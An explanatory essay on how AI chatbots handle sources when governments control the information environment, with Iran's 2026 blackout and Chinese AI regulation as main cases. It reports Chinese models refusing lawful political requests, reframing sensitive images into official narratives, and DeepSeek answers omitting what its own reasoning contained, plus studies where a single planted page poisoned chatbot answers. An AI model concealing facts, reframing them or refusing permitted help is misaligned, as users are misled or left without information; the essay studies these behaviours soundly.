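# How AI systems should weigh sources when local authorities control the information environment

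## How authorities control information, and how an AI system answers from what is left

In a controlled information environment, the authorities decide most of what anyone can publish or check about a place. They do this through ownership, censorship, licensing, denial of access or shutdowns. When someone asks an AI system about an event there, such as how many people died at a demonstration, the system has to work from material that the government either released or failed to stop, none of which is clearly reliable.

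In 2026 the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) rated conditions for the press "difficult" or "very serious" in more than half the world's countries, for the first time in the 25 years of its index, according to CBS News' *Press freedom worldwide is at lowest level in 25 years*.

### How a government controls what gets out

A government has the most direct control over an outlet it owns, because it pays the people who run the newsroom and can replace them. *Independence Under Siege* (Dragomir and Jasin, 2025) surveyed 606 state-linked and public outlets in 170 countries and classified 512 of them, about 85%, as under government control or capture.

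Licensing gives the state power over newspapers it doesn't own. A ministry that issues permits can withdraw them, and the security services can pressure permit holders long before that happens. In November 2025, the licence holder of the Iranian newspaper Ham-Mihan complained that the intelligence arm of the Revolutionary Guards was summoning and threatening the paper's journalists, according to IranWire, a news site that Iranian journalists run from abroad. Two months later, the authorities banned the paper over its coverage of the January protests. Even a licensed publisher may be unable to report freely. After missiles struck near his home in 2026, the magazine editor Hadi Kasaeizadeh told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) that he could not photograph what was in front of him and that "my press card and even my official publishing license meant nothing".

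Some censorship is formal. Iran's Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance usually has to approve coverage before a journalist starts on it, according to The Times of Israel's *Tightened restrictions stifle press across Middle East, fogging coverage of war*. Much of the rest is informal and happens by phone. CPJ reported that in the days before Iran cut the internet in January 2026, journalists there described warnings and summonses telling them not to cover events. When an editor drops a story after such a call, the story leaves no trace.

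The threat of arrest backs up the phone call. CPJ's *Journalist jailings imperil a free press worldwide* (2026) counted 330 journalists in prison for their work on 1 December 2025, 61% of them on anti-state charges. But a single country's count is a poor guide to its press freedom. Iran held five on that date, down from 55 in 2022, and within weeks it had imposed one of the most severe blackouts anywhere. Governments can also target journalists' finances. In April 2026 Iran's judiciary ordered officials to seize journalists' assets and freeze their bank accounts, according to CPJ's *Press freedom violations in the Middle East during the Iran war* (2026).

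Governments use visas to keep foreign reporters out or make them careful. A foreign correspondent going to Iran needs a press visa and permission from a foreign ministry office, according to guidance from Foreign Press USA. Democracies also restrict access. Israel has prevented outside media from entering Gaza independently, and a July 2026 rule cut the stay of most foreign journalists in the United States to eight months, and of Chinese journalists to three, according to Poynter's *DHS issues rule restricting duration of I visas for foreign journalists* (2026).

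An internet shutdown cuts off everyone at once, including bystanders with phones. Access Now's *Rising and resisting in the darkness* (2026) recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most in any year so far. At least 70 of them coincided with grave abuses such as killings or torture. Satellite internet used to offer a way around shutdowns, but authorities and armed groups also cut it 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024.

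These methods serve two ends, publishing falsehoods and preventing publication. The difference matters for an AI system because a false statement can be checked against a hospital register or a video, but when nobody can publish, there is nothing to check, and from far away an unreported killing looks much like no killing. In January 2026 Iran did both. RSF's *Media blackout in Iran* describes how calls, news sites and Telegram news channels inside the country went dead from the evening of 8 January. The only channel publishing from the next day belonged to Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, and it carried only the official line on the protests. RSF noted in a later alert of the same title that Press TV, the state's foreign-language broadcaster, was fully operational on 20 January, while independent newsrooms were silent. The blackout therefore helped the propaganda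 by removing reports that might have appeared next to it.

Officials seem to have found that total silence has drawbacks too. According to Iran International, itself an exile outlet, they called newspaper editors back after about a week because empty newsstands spoiled the impression of normal life. The papers resumed publishing, but their journalists could not resume reporting because most still had no internet.

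### Who can still report

State-controlled media are outlets whose editorial line a government sets, whether or not it owns them. They often have the best access, since officials talk to them and soldiers let them through. DW reported that only a few outlets close to the security establishment appeared to have reliable access to the global internet during Iran's 2026 shutdown. State-controlled media are also the main channel for the official account, which is what a government or its agencies say happened, including their statistics. They are not free to report everything they see, because an editor who publishes a damaging truth risks a career or worse, while a convenient mistake carries very little risk. How badly this distorts their reporting depends on the subject. In the war with the United States and Israel that began at the end of February 2026, Iranian state media reported dead civilians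 and wrecked homes but left out military losses.

Surviving local outlets are those inside the country that the government does not run and has not closed. Their reporters know the area and can sometimes reach a hospital or a family. Before its ban, Ham-Mihan reported that the protests had spread to at least 100 cities and that many people were injured in Mashhad, Izeh and Ramhormoz, but noted that the total number of dead and injured was unclear. Editors at such outlets want to inform their readers but also to stay open, and the police can easily reach their staff. An outlet's failure to report an event is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

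An exile source (or diaspora source) is an outlet, rights group or witness network that people from the country run from abroad. It can publish what would put a local editor in prison. But it relies on calls, videos and relatives inside the country, and a shutdown cuts off that contact. Many exile sources oppose the government they cover, which gives them a reason to believe the worst of it. Their contacts at home risk arrest, while the newsroom abroad is more likely to run out of money. *Media in the Global South are fighting for survival*, a 2026 press release from the media-development body DW Akademie, lists exile newsrooms among those closest to closure. Funders have their own interests and can withdraw suddenly. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia broadcast into closed countries on American public money. Dragomir and Jasin recount that the broadcasters of the agency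 they belong to mostly went dormant in 2025, after the Trump administration took direct control and froze funds.

A news agency, or wire service, is an organisation such as Reuters, AP or AFP whose reports other outlets republish. Its customers are in many countries and hold opposing politics, so its business depends mostly on a reputation for accuracy. Its weak point is access. AFP is one of the few international outlets with a bureau in Tehran, but its reporters could not visit a school in the south of the country after a strike hit it, according to Business Recorder's *Journalists face restrictions, detention covering Mideast war* (2026). An agency with a bureau can also be pressured by the threat of losing it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Iran expands restrictions on distribution of news content by international media outlets* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the culture ministry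 ordered foreign outlets in Tehran, including AP, to attach a notice restricting use by Israeli media to everything they sent out, and made each outlet answerable for breaches.

### Seven levels of state control

"State media" is a loose label that on some definitions covers both the BBC and Press TV, though their editors do not answer to governments in the same way. State Media Monitor, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center, sorts outlets by three tests, set out in *The State Media Matrix*. The funding test is whether direct state support makes up at least half the annual budget. The ownership and governance test is whether the government owns a majority of the outlet or has appointed a majority of its board on political grounds. The editorial control test, the hardest to assess, is whether journalists can make coverage decisions independently. Evidence that they can includes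 statutes that bind the management and genuinely independent oversight.

| Level | Main funding | Ownership and governance | Who decides coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled media | State | State | State |
| Captured public or state-managed media | Varies | State | State |
| Captured private media | Commercial, but dependent on state contracts or advertising | Private | State |
| Independent state-funded and state-managed media | State | State | Newsroom |
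| Independent state-funded media | State | Independent | Newsroom |
| Independent state-managed media | Mostly non-state | State | Newsroom |
| Independent public media | Insulated from government | Insulated from government | Newsroom |

People ordinarily use "state-controlled" for outlets in any of the top three rows. State Media Monitor reserves the term for outlets where the government has every form of control, and Dragomir and Jasin put 392 of their 606 outlets in that category and 19 in the bottom row. State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in the Middle East and North Africa* (2026) classifies Tasnim as captured private, so a filter that looked only for state ownership would let through the one agency that kept publishing during the blackout. People dispute where particular outlets belong, and the levels measure who can interfere with a newsroom, not whether a given report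 is true.

### One question through an AI system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many people died in Mashhad during Iran's protests of January 2026, a month for which published death tolls differ widely. The model starts from what it learned in training. If its developers gathered their text before 2026, it has no figures for the event, but it does have associations, such as which outlets usually go with which claims. A source gains weight in training by being plentiful and free to copy. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues looked for pages from state and public media in the kind of web text that developers train on. Among the English pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, and the last jump came largely because independent publishers barred web crawlers. Developers can also reduce a source's influence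 before any user asks a question, by leaving it out of the training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a training set that excludes the domains the EU has sanctioned, among them the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites.

The system then either answers from memory or uses retrieval, which means searching for documents and putting them before the model. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on Kremlin-linked claims. They left it to each chatbot whether to search because, according to the appendix, they assumed that most users never change that setting.

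If an AI system does search, the wording of the question affects which sources it uses. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of the answers to neutral questions and 24% of the answers to questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. The evidence on language is mixed. Maristany de las Casas found only small differences between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, reports that chatbots did worse on news questions in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, but she works for NewsGuard, which sells a product for catching such errors. The risk may depend on how much independent reporting exists in a language, though Spanish, which appears on both lists, fits that explanation badly. If so, a question in Persian would be riskier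 than one in German. Uyghur is an extreme case, with state media of all kinds supplying 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages in the collection that Li and colleagues examined.

The next problem is a lack of documents. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) gave that name to search terms for which the available data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". With few or no reliable pages to find, a search returns whatever exists. One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that almost nobody had looked up before a gunman attacked its church in November 2017. Within hours, activists had filled the results with a false story that the killer belonged to the far left. Reporters could go to Texas and correct it, but a shutdown creates the same kind of void deliberately and also keeps reporters away. The sources still online then gain weight simply because they are available,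 and very little material is enough to affect an answer. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted pages on thinly covered subjects and found that a single page could make its way into a chatbot's answer.

Suppose the search returns five pages on Mashhad and three of them agree. That agreement may mean little if there is source dependence, where several reports go back to one origin and so count as fewer pieces of evidence than they seem. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) describes this in terms of probability. If two sources are independent, the chance of both supplying the data they do is the product of the separate chances, Pr(D₁, D₂) = Pr(D₁) × Pr(D₂), and a pair that departs from this is probably dependent. In the paper's example, three sources list the employers of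 five researchers, and a majority vote gets four right and ties on the fifth. Two more sources then copy the least accurate of the three, one of them with a small change, and the vote comes out wrong on three of the five researchers.

A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than agreement alone, because accurate sources also agree, but sources working separately seldom make the same mistake. News sites often copy openly. Fresh News, a Cambodian site, regularly republishes the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Copying can also be hard to spot. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing, alongside verified sources, an Azerbaijani site's repost of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Respectable outlets create the same problem when twenty newspapers run one agency dispatch or all quote the same exile group's count.

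When pages conflict, the model has to favour one, combine them or report the disagreement, and the mix of documents can change its answer. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's own state media, the models' answers on territorial disputes moved toward that country's claims.

The last adjustment is in the wording of the answer. Guerra and colleagues distinguish four ways an answer can treat a retrieved page: use its content without a link, use it with a link, list the link alone, or leave the page out. A user who sees a figure with no link can't tell whose figure it is. Verbs and labels also matter, since "forty people died" states the page's claim as fact, while "officials put the dead at forty" attributes it. Alyukov and colleagues found that about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing their claims presented those sites as part of a landscape of "conflicting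 reports", which can make a claim seem unresolved even when the evidence is against it.

People disagree about what a system should do with all this, and they propose four approaches. It could give the local authority's account as the answer. It could rely on a list of approved outlets and exclude state-controlled media. It could report every side, say who makes each claim, and let the reader judge. Or it could weigh each claim by its source's interests, access and independence, and tell the user which account the evidence favours and how strongly.

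## Following the local authority

A system that follows the local authority uses the official account as its default answer. If a user asks how many people died in Mashhad, it gives the government's figure, sets rival counts aside, and changes its answer only if the government revises the figure. The case for this approach is stronger than it may look from a country with a free press, though hardly anyone would defend it for every government and every subject.

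### The case for the official account

A state holds the death registers, hospital admissions and court files, while a newsroom abroad may have only a dozen phone calls to go on. If the two disagree about a number, the state is better placed to have counted correctly. Foreign reporters can also be badly wrong about countries they barely know. They may not speak the language, may depend on whoever speaks English, and face few consequences for a mistake about a distant province.

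Self-government is another reason to follow the local authority. Every country limits what people may publish, and it isn't obvious why a company in San Francisco should decide which limits count in Abu Dhabi. Foreign models aren't neutral either. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically prominent people and judged how favourably each model portrayed them. The models' leanings varied with the region they came from and the language of the prompt. This gives a government some evidence for suspecting that an American chatbot has American political leanings.

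A service also has to obey the law where it operates. If it doesn't, the authorities can fine or block it, and its users may lose access.

These arguments support three claims that people often confuse. The first is about evidence: officials know best, so their account is more likely to be true than its rivals. The second is about conduct: companies must obey local law, whatever the evidence shows. A company could obey an order not to publish a death toll while believing the toll to be accurate. The third is about good service: users deserve answers that fit their setting. A company could answer in Persian, name local hospitals, and still give a figure that the government rejects. Only the first claim would make the official figure the correct answer to the question about Mashhad.

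### What governments require

China has the most detailed rules. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability, as well as "fake and harmful information". It also requires providers to make their output more accurate and reliable. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires a security assessment for any service that could shape public opinion.

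These articles mostly ban statements that might harm the state, and true statements can harm a nation's image too. None of the articles requires a chatbot to repeat official statistics.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets tests for compliance with the rules. It lists 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must contain none of them. An appendix on assessment methods describes two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first covers risks such as subversion and damage to the national image, and the model should refuse at least 95% of its questions. The second includes questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and the model should refuse no more than 5% of them. A developer therefore can't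 pass by making the model refuse every political question. The model has to discuss Chinese history without producing banned content, and the easiest way to do that is probably to give an answer close to the official one.

The standard also measures accuracy partly by agreement with "mainstream perception", which a government that controls the press has partly shaped. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it. The American research centre that translated the standard doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies release models so quickly. Regulators do enforce some of the rules, though. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign during which the internet regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that other companies had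 improved their blocking of sensitive content.

Russia relies more on rewards. Its AI law took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers models with at least one billion parameters. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) explains that developers who want state support can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for a model, which requires an assessment against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". When Kuteynikov and Popovets wrote in October, the government had not adopted a procedure for this. Under the plan circulating at the time, accredited laboratories would test a model's answers, try to bypass its safeguards and score it on a benchmark built from a presidential list of values. The test would be voluntary, and the rewards for passing would include access to public procurement, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно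 будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). The authorities also considered banning foreign models but dropped the idea in June, according to CNews' *Российские власти передумали запрещать иностранные нейросети* (2026). A foreign chatbot can therefore operate in Russia without taking the values test, although Kuteynikov and Popovets note that other parts of the law may apply to foreign developers with Russian users.

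### How far developers let answers vary

In May 2025, OpenAI began courting governments by promising AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that it was unclear at the time how far the company would customise ChatGPT for them.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) gives a partial answer. Adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law forces an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the content. The company's pilot in Estonia, a ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum, shows how much adaptation is possible without changing disputed facts.

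OpenAI makes the promise about facts for products that it offers directly to consumers. Its rules against manipulation and persecution apply to every deployment, but it's less clear that the promise about facts would bind a version built for a government. In February 2026 OpenAI was working on such a version for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the president's brother. According to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), someone who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The policy also has a tension, because an omission changes the balance of facts even when a notice announces it. If ChatGPT gave an official death toll and left out a higher count from hospitals, the user would still see a different balance of evidence.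 In effect, OpenAI makes an exception for the law and relies on the notice to make up for what is left out.

### What obedience produces

Chinese models provide the best evidence of what happens when developers build models to follow a government's content rules. Researchers can't observe the developers' decisions, so they compare the models' outputs.

NewsGuard's August 2026 audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time. Ten Western chatbots failed 24% of the time, which is also a poor result. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond on subjects sensitive to Beijing, so the 53% doesn't measure how often they spread falsehoods. A refusal is bad because it leaves the user without a correction, but it doesn't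 tell the user anything untrue.

Pan and Xu measured refusals and errors separately. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 3%. They also counted answers that conveyed none of the key facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time and the American models between 6% and 10%. BaiChuan, which refused most often, gave them about 8% of the time, within the American range. In one error, a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

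Decades of censorship have thinned out Chinese training text, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the results. If it did, the Chinese models should do much better in English. They did only somewhat better, and the difference between languages was far smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap in refusals also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against general weakness as the cause. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, dated from before the 2023 rules. That is consistent with an effect of regulation, but ChatGLM also originated at a university, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the difference.

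DeepSeek's reasoning sometimes contained material that its answers left out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare how many of the topic's keywords appeared in each text. The system blocked 12 topics outright (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the answer dropped every keyword that the reasoning contained. Neither result occurred for any of 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage.

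Keywords are a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a protest in other words, and the comparison prompts also left out the phrase "in China". Still, in those 72 cases the model had produced text on the subject and then given an answer without its key terms, so ignorance doesn't explain the missing terms.

Whether a model refuses a request can also depend on the place the request concerns. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. The models also refused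 more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government. These results make general caution a poor explanation for the refusals, but they don't measure accuracy, because the requests were for help and not for facts. In a repeat of the test in Chinese, 23% of the political answers deflected without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

A model that stops refusing has not necessarily become more informative. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that read images as well as text, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials. Most trials asked for a neutral description of a politically sensitive picture. Another AI model then judged separately whether each answer refused and whether it advanced the Chinese government's narrative against the documented facts.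 One answer turned the tanks on Chang'an Avenue into a "military parade", and another turned a detention facility into a "vocational skills education and training center". Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, such framing became much more common while refusals fell overall:

| Model | Released | Official framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | August 2024 | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | January 2025 | 7.2% | 5.4% |
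| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | November 2025 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Four generations are too few to establish a trend statistically, and the models also changed in size and design. All are small, with seven to nine billion parameters. "Official framing" is a matter of judgment, and the three human experts who checked a sample agreed only modestly. But the AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts flagged, so the true rates may well be higher. The direction of the change is also what one would expect if developers were working towards a test that penalises refusals on Chinese history and answers that damage the national image, though Yang and colleagues don't show that this is the reason.

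One advantage of refusal over reframing is that the user can see it. Yang and colleagues call refusal "an honest signal". A user who is refused can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who reads a fluent description of a training centre has no reason to do either.

### Knowing is not telling

The case for deferring to officials rests on their access to records, which lets them give the right number. Whether they do so depends on what the government stands to lose. If a ministry would announce forty deaths whether forty or four hundred people had died, its announcement is no evidence for forty over four hundred, however good its records are. The accuracy of official statistics varies with the subject, and the same ministry's count of births may deserve trust because nobody has much to gain by changing it. An admission of four hundred deaths would also be strong evidence, because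 it would hurt the ministry. This doesn't support trusting the government by default, least of all on killings by its own forces.

Iran's government could know more than anyone else about the deaths of January 2026 partly because it had cut phone service and silenced newsrooms. If AI systems treated the best-informed party as the authority under those conditions, they would further reward the government for the blackout.

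Residents have local knowledge, as officials do. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, when DeepSeek was asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, it defended the suppression of protesting parents and restrictions on press coverage on the grounds that these would prevent "unnecessary social panic". Because the parents also lived there, an argument from local knowledge ought to count in their favour at least as much as in the provincial authorities'.

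The duty to obey the law is a better argument, but it applies to what a company prints in a country and doesn't change the best estimate of how many people died. A legal duty to withhold a statement is no evidence that the statement is false. China's rules list harm to the nation's image separately from fake information, which would be pointless if the rules covered only falsehoods. A ban isn't evidence that a statement is true either, since Germany forbids Holocaust denial, which is false.

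Some models also distort more than the Chinese rules require. Refusing to discuss Liu Xiaobo may satisfy those rules, but inventing a career in nuclear weapons for him breaches their requirement of accuracy. The models' habits also persist outside China, where the legal duty doesn't apply. Anyone can download the Qwen models, and Lin and Blachez note that businesses outside China are adopting Chinese models for their low price. A company in Brazil that builds on one of them could pass on Beijing's framing to its customers without ever being subject to Chinese law.

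Respect for self-government is a reason to follow the local authority, and it deserves more weight than critics usually give it. A country may reasonably decide how its schools teach history or what counts as defamation, and a foreign company should need a good reason to override those decisions. But this argument assumes that the people made the decisions. When the authorities control the information environment, people can't freely find out what the rules conceal, so it's hard to treat the rules as their considered choice.

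Fitting an answer to the user's setting is a good reason to use the right dialect and mention the right hospitals, but not to change the death count, because the number of people who died in Mashhad is the same in Persian and in English. In practice, models change more than the dialect. Yang and colleagues found official framing in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, so the readers who live under the censorship get the most of its narrative. The rate was higher for Chinese prompts in every model they tested, including the two from outside China.

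### Staying, leaving and telling users what is missing

A company might accept all this and still argue that staying in a country helps its users more than leaving. A foreign service that doesn't comply does risk being blocked. Article 20 of the Chinese rules provides for technical measures against such services, and China had begun to block ChatGPT before the rules existed. Most people ask a chatbot about homework, symptoms or code. If the service goes, they avoid a few censored answers on politics but lose all that other help, and they may turn to a domestic model that reframes more.

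How good this reply is depends on what the company has to do to stay. A service that answers most questions well and openly declines the rest leaves its users better off than no service would. But if it presents the official account as fact, they are no better off, at least on the censored subjects, because without an answer they might have kept looking. The reply also depends on what else people can use. Albergotti points out that people under strict censorship may switch to open models that run on their own devices without restrictions, in which case a company's departure hurts them less. But that takes a capable device and some skill, and as the Qwen results show, an open model can carry a government's framing in its weights.

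OpenAI promises to tell users when something is missing. This answers the complaint about deception and gives users a reason to look elsewhere, but it doesn't give them the missing fact. Looking elsewhere can also be dangerous, because Article 14 of the Chinese rules requires providers to act against users who do something illegal with the service, keep the records and report them. A government could also forbid the notice, since saying that the law has removed a death toll shows that there is a toll to hide. The company would then have to choose between silent censorship and leaving, and the argument for staying would be much weaker.

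A notice also works only for omissions the company knows about. A filter that blocks a topic can trigger one automatically, but there is no such trigger for framing the model picked up in training. Yang and colleagues tried automatic detectors based on keywords and answer length, which together still missed 83.5% of the answers that advanced the official narrative.

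## Relying on approved outlets and excluding state media

A system that relies on approved outlets answers only from sources chosen before the user asks anything. Its developer, or a ratings company or government that the developer trusts, selects outlets based on how independent or careful they are. If a user asked how many people died in Mashhad, the system would look for a report from AFP or the BBC and would not open one from Tasnim.

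Developers can restrict sources with an approved list, which admits only the outlets on it, or a blocklist, which admits all outlets except those on it. The French company Mistral has used an approved list for part of its chatbot Le Chat, since renamed Vibe. Mistral AI announced a partnership with AFP in *Purr-fectly informed* (2025), and its *Browse the web with Le Chat* describes a news search limited to two "verified" agencies, AFP and AP. Le Chat could also search the open web, where that limit didn't apply. The developers of TildeOpen used a blocklist to keep EU-sanctioned domains out of their training text.

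### Judging outlets in advance

People can take time to judge an outlet's independence and can use evidence that a chatbot never sees. State Media Monitor's *2025 State Media Study* (2025) drew on interviews with local experts and journalists, who may know, for example, which official phoned a newsroom. A chatbot that judges each article on its own has only a few seconds and the text of the page, which a propagandist may have written to look like ordinary journalism.

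Models have made basic mistakes in identifying state media. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, collected the outlets that three chatbots cited in late 2025 and asked various models which were state-aligned. According to FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), Claude missed Iran's Press TV and added Cuba's state news agency, which wasn't among the outlets. Newer models probably recognise more outlets, but that helps less when an outlet is disguised. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a test of five models by the British think tank Demos. The test used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group but was created by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. All five models cited the group favourably in some answers, although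 the United States and the EU had already sanctioned it and checking sanctions lists would have identified it. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model Demos tested.

An approved list also resists flooding. The Pravda network had 286 active sites in April 2026, and an approved list excludes all of them and any added later, while a blocklist must add each new site. NewsGuard's *Mistral Le Chat AI chatbot repeats falsehoods half the time* describes how Le Chat confirmed an invented story that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a Boeing 747 to convert into a "doomsday plane". One of the chatbot's sources was a fake European news site registered a day before it published the story. A blocklist was unlikely to include that site when the story came out.

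One experiment gives some support for keeping state media out of retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and compared the answers with reference answers taken from Wikipedia. Retrieving from Wikipedia improved agreement in seven of eight settings, but the choice of reference answers gave it a large advantage. Retrieving from state media reduced agreement in eight of sixteen settings and improved it in only two. This shows that state media moved the models away from Wikipedia's position on disputed territories, but not that it made their answers wrong.

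### Who makes the lists

Maristany de las Casas, writing for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, wants AI companies to keep a shared register of state-attributed sources. The register would cover sanctioned media and known covert operations, and chatbots would block or label the Russian sources on it. FDD asks each company to build its own index with help from regional experts, rank state-aligned outlets lower, and label them in citations.

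AI companies could also buy ratings from a company such as NewsGuard, which scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria. The criterion with the most weight is whether a site repeatedly publishes false content. Others cover corrections, headlines, the separation of news from opinion and disclosure of ownership. A site doesn't fail just because a state owns it. NewsGuard sells these ratings, so it benefits when AI companies decide they need them.

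Press-freedom indices are free to use, but they rate countries rather than individual outlets. They measure the pressure on journalists, and some of the journalists under the most pressure are resisting it. FDD suggests using the rating of an outlet's home country as one factor in classifying the outlet. That would count against Ham-Mihan, the newspaper that Iran banned for its protest coverage, because it published in Iran.

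Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep an unusually detailed public list of source ratings. When an outlet repeatedly causes arguments, they debate it openly and record the outcome. The grades run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should normally avoid the outlet altogether. Many grades have topic limits. Editors have rated Al Jazeera generally reliable but warned of bias on the Arab-Israeli conflict and on matters in which Qatar has an interest. In 2019 they judged Turkey's Anadolu Agency generally unreliable on controversial subjects and international politics, but did not settle how far to trust its other reporting.

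FDD distrusts this process. It cites an Anti-Defamation League investigation that found at least 30 Wikipedia editors working together to manipulate coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Wikipedia's editors had decided in 2024 that the League was generally unreliable on that conflict. People who grade sources often have a position on the subjects the sources cover, and a developer who adopts their grades also adopts some of that position.

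In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. This is stronger evidence for the ratings of well-known Western sites, which made up most of what the experts had rated, than for the rating of a provincial news site in Persian. The raters also read the same fact-checks and share ideas about what good journalism looks like, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

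Gaps in coverage are the bigger problem in controlled information environments. NewsGuard built its site ratings mainly around North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. State Media Monitor reaches much further, but it classifies state-linked and public outlets, which leaves out most exile newsrooms and small independent papers. Developers therefore have to decide how to treat unrated outlets. An approved list excludes many honest reporters in the countries that have the fewest of them, while a blocklist lets those reporters in along with new fake sites.

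### Al Jazeera, Anadolu and the Voice of America

FDD argues that state alignment is much easier to judge than bias, because ownership and editorial independence are matters of fact. This is partly right, since nobody seriously disputes who runs Press TV. But FDD also calls creating an agreed index of reputable outlets "an inherently fraught exercise", and some large outlets illustrate the difficulty.

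Al Jazeera is a private foundation under Qatari law and denies that the government controls it. FDD counts it as state-aligned propaganda because the Qatari government provides most of its money, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar has no free press. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* classifies the network as "state-controlled" for every year from 2022 to 2026. It cites estimates that the state often supplies more than 90% of the network's funding, though the network doesn't publish accounts that would confirm them. In September 2025 the network appointed a member of the ruling family, a former ambassador, as director general.

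Yet the same profile describes journalism that Press TV could not match. Al Jazeera English has often won praise for its field reporting and investigations, and the network's coverage has irritated governments across the Middle East. Its restraint applies to Qatar's domestic affairs, ruling family and foreign-policy interests, and academic studies find the Arabic channel more constrained than the English one. A single grade for the network is therefore misleading. Blocking Al Jazeera removes good reporting on many countries, while approving it without limits means that a user who asks about migrant workers in Doha gets an answer from an outlet that largely avoids the subject.

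FDD puts Anadolu in the same category, with better reason, because the agency is state-run and its editorial line represents the Turkish government's agenda. Li and colleagues, using State Media Monitor's labels, also count all the English pages from Turkey's state media as controlled. But government control matters much more for a report on Turkish police than for one on an earthquake in Peru.

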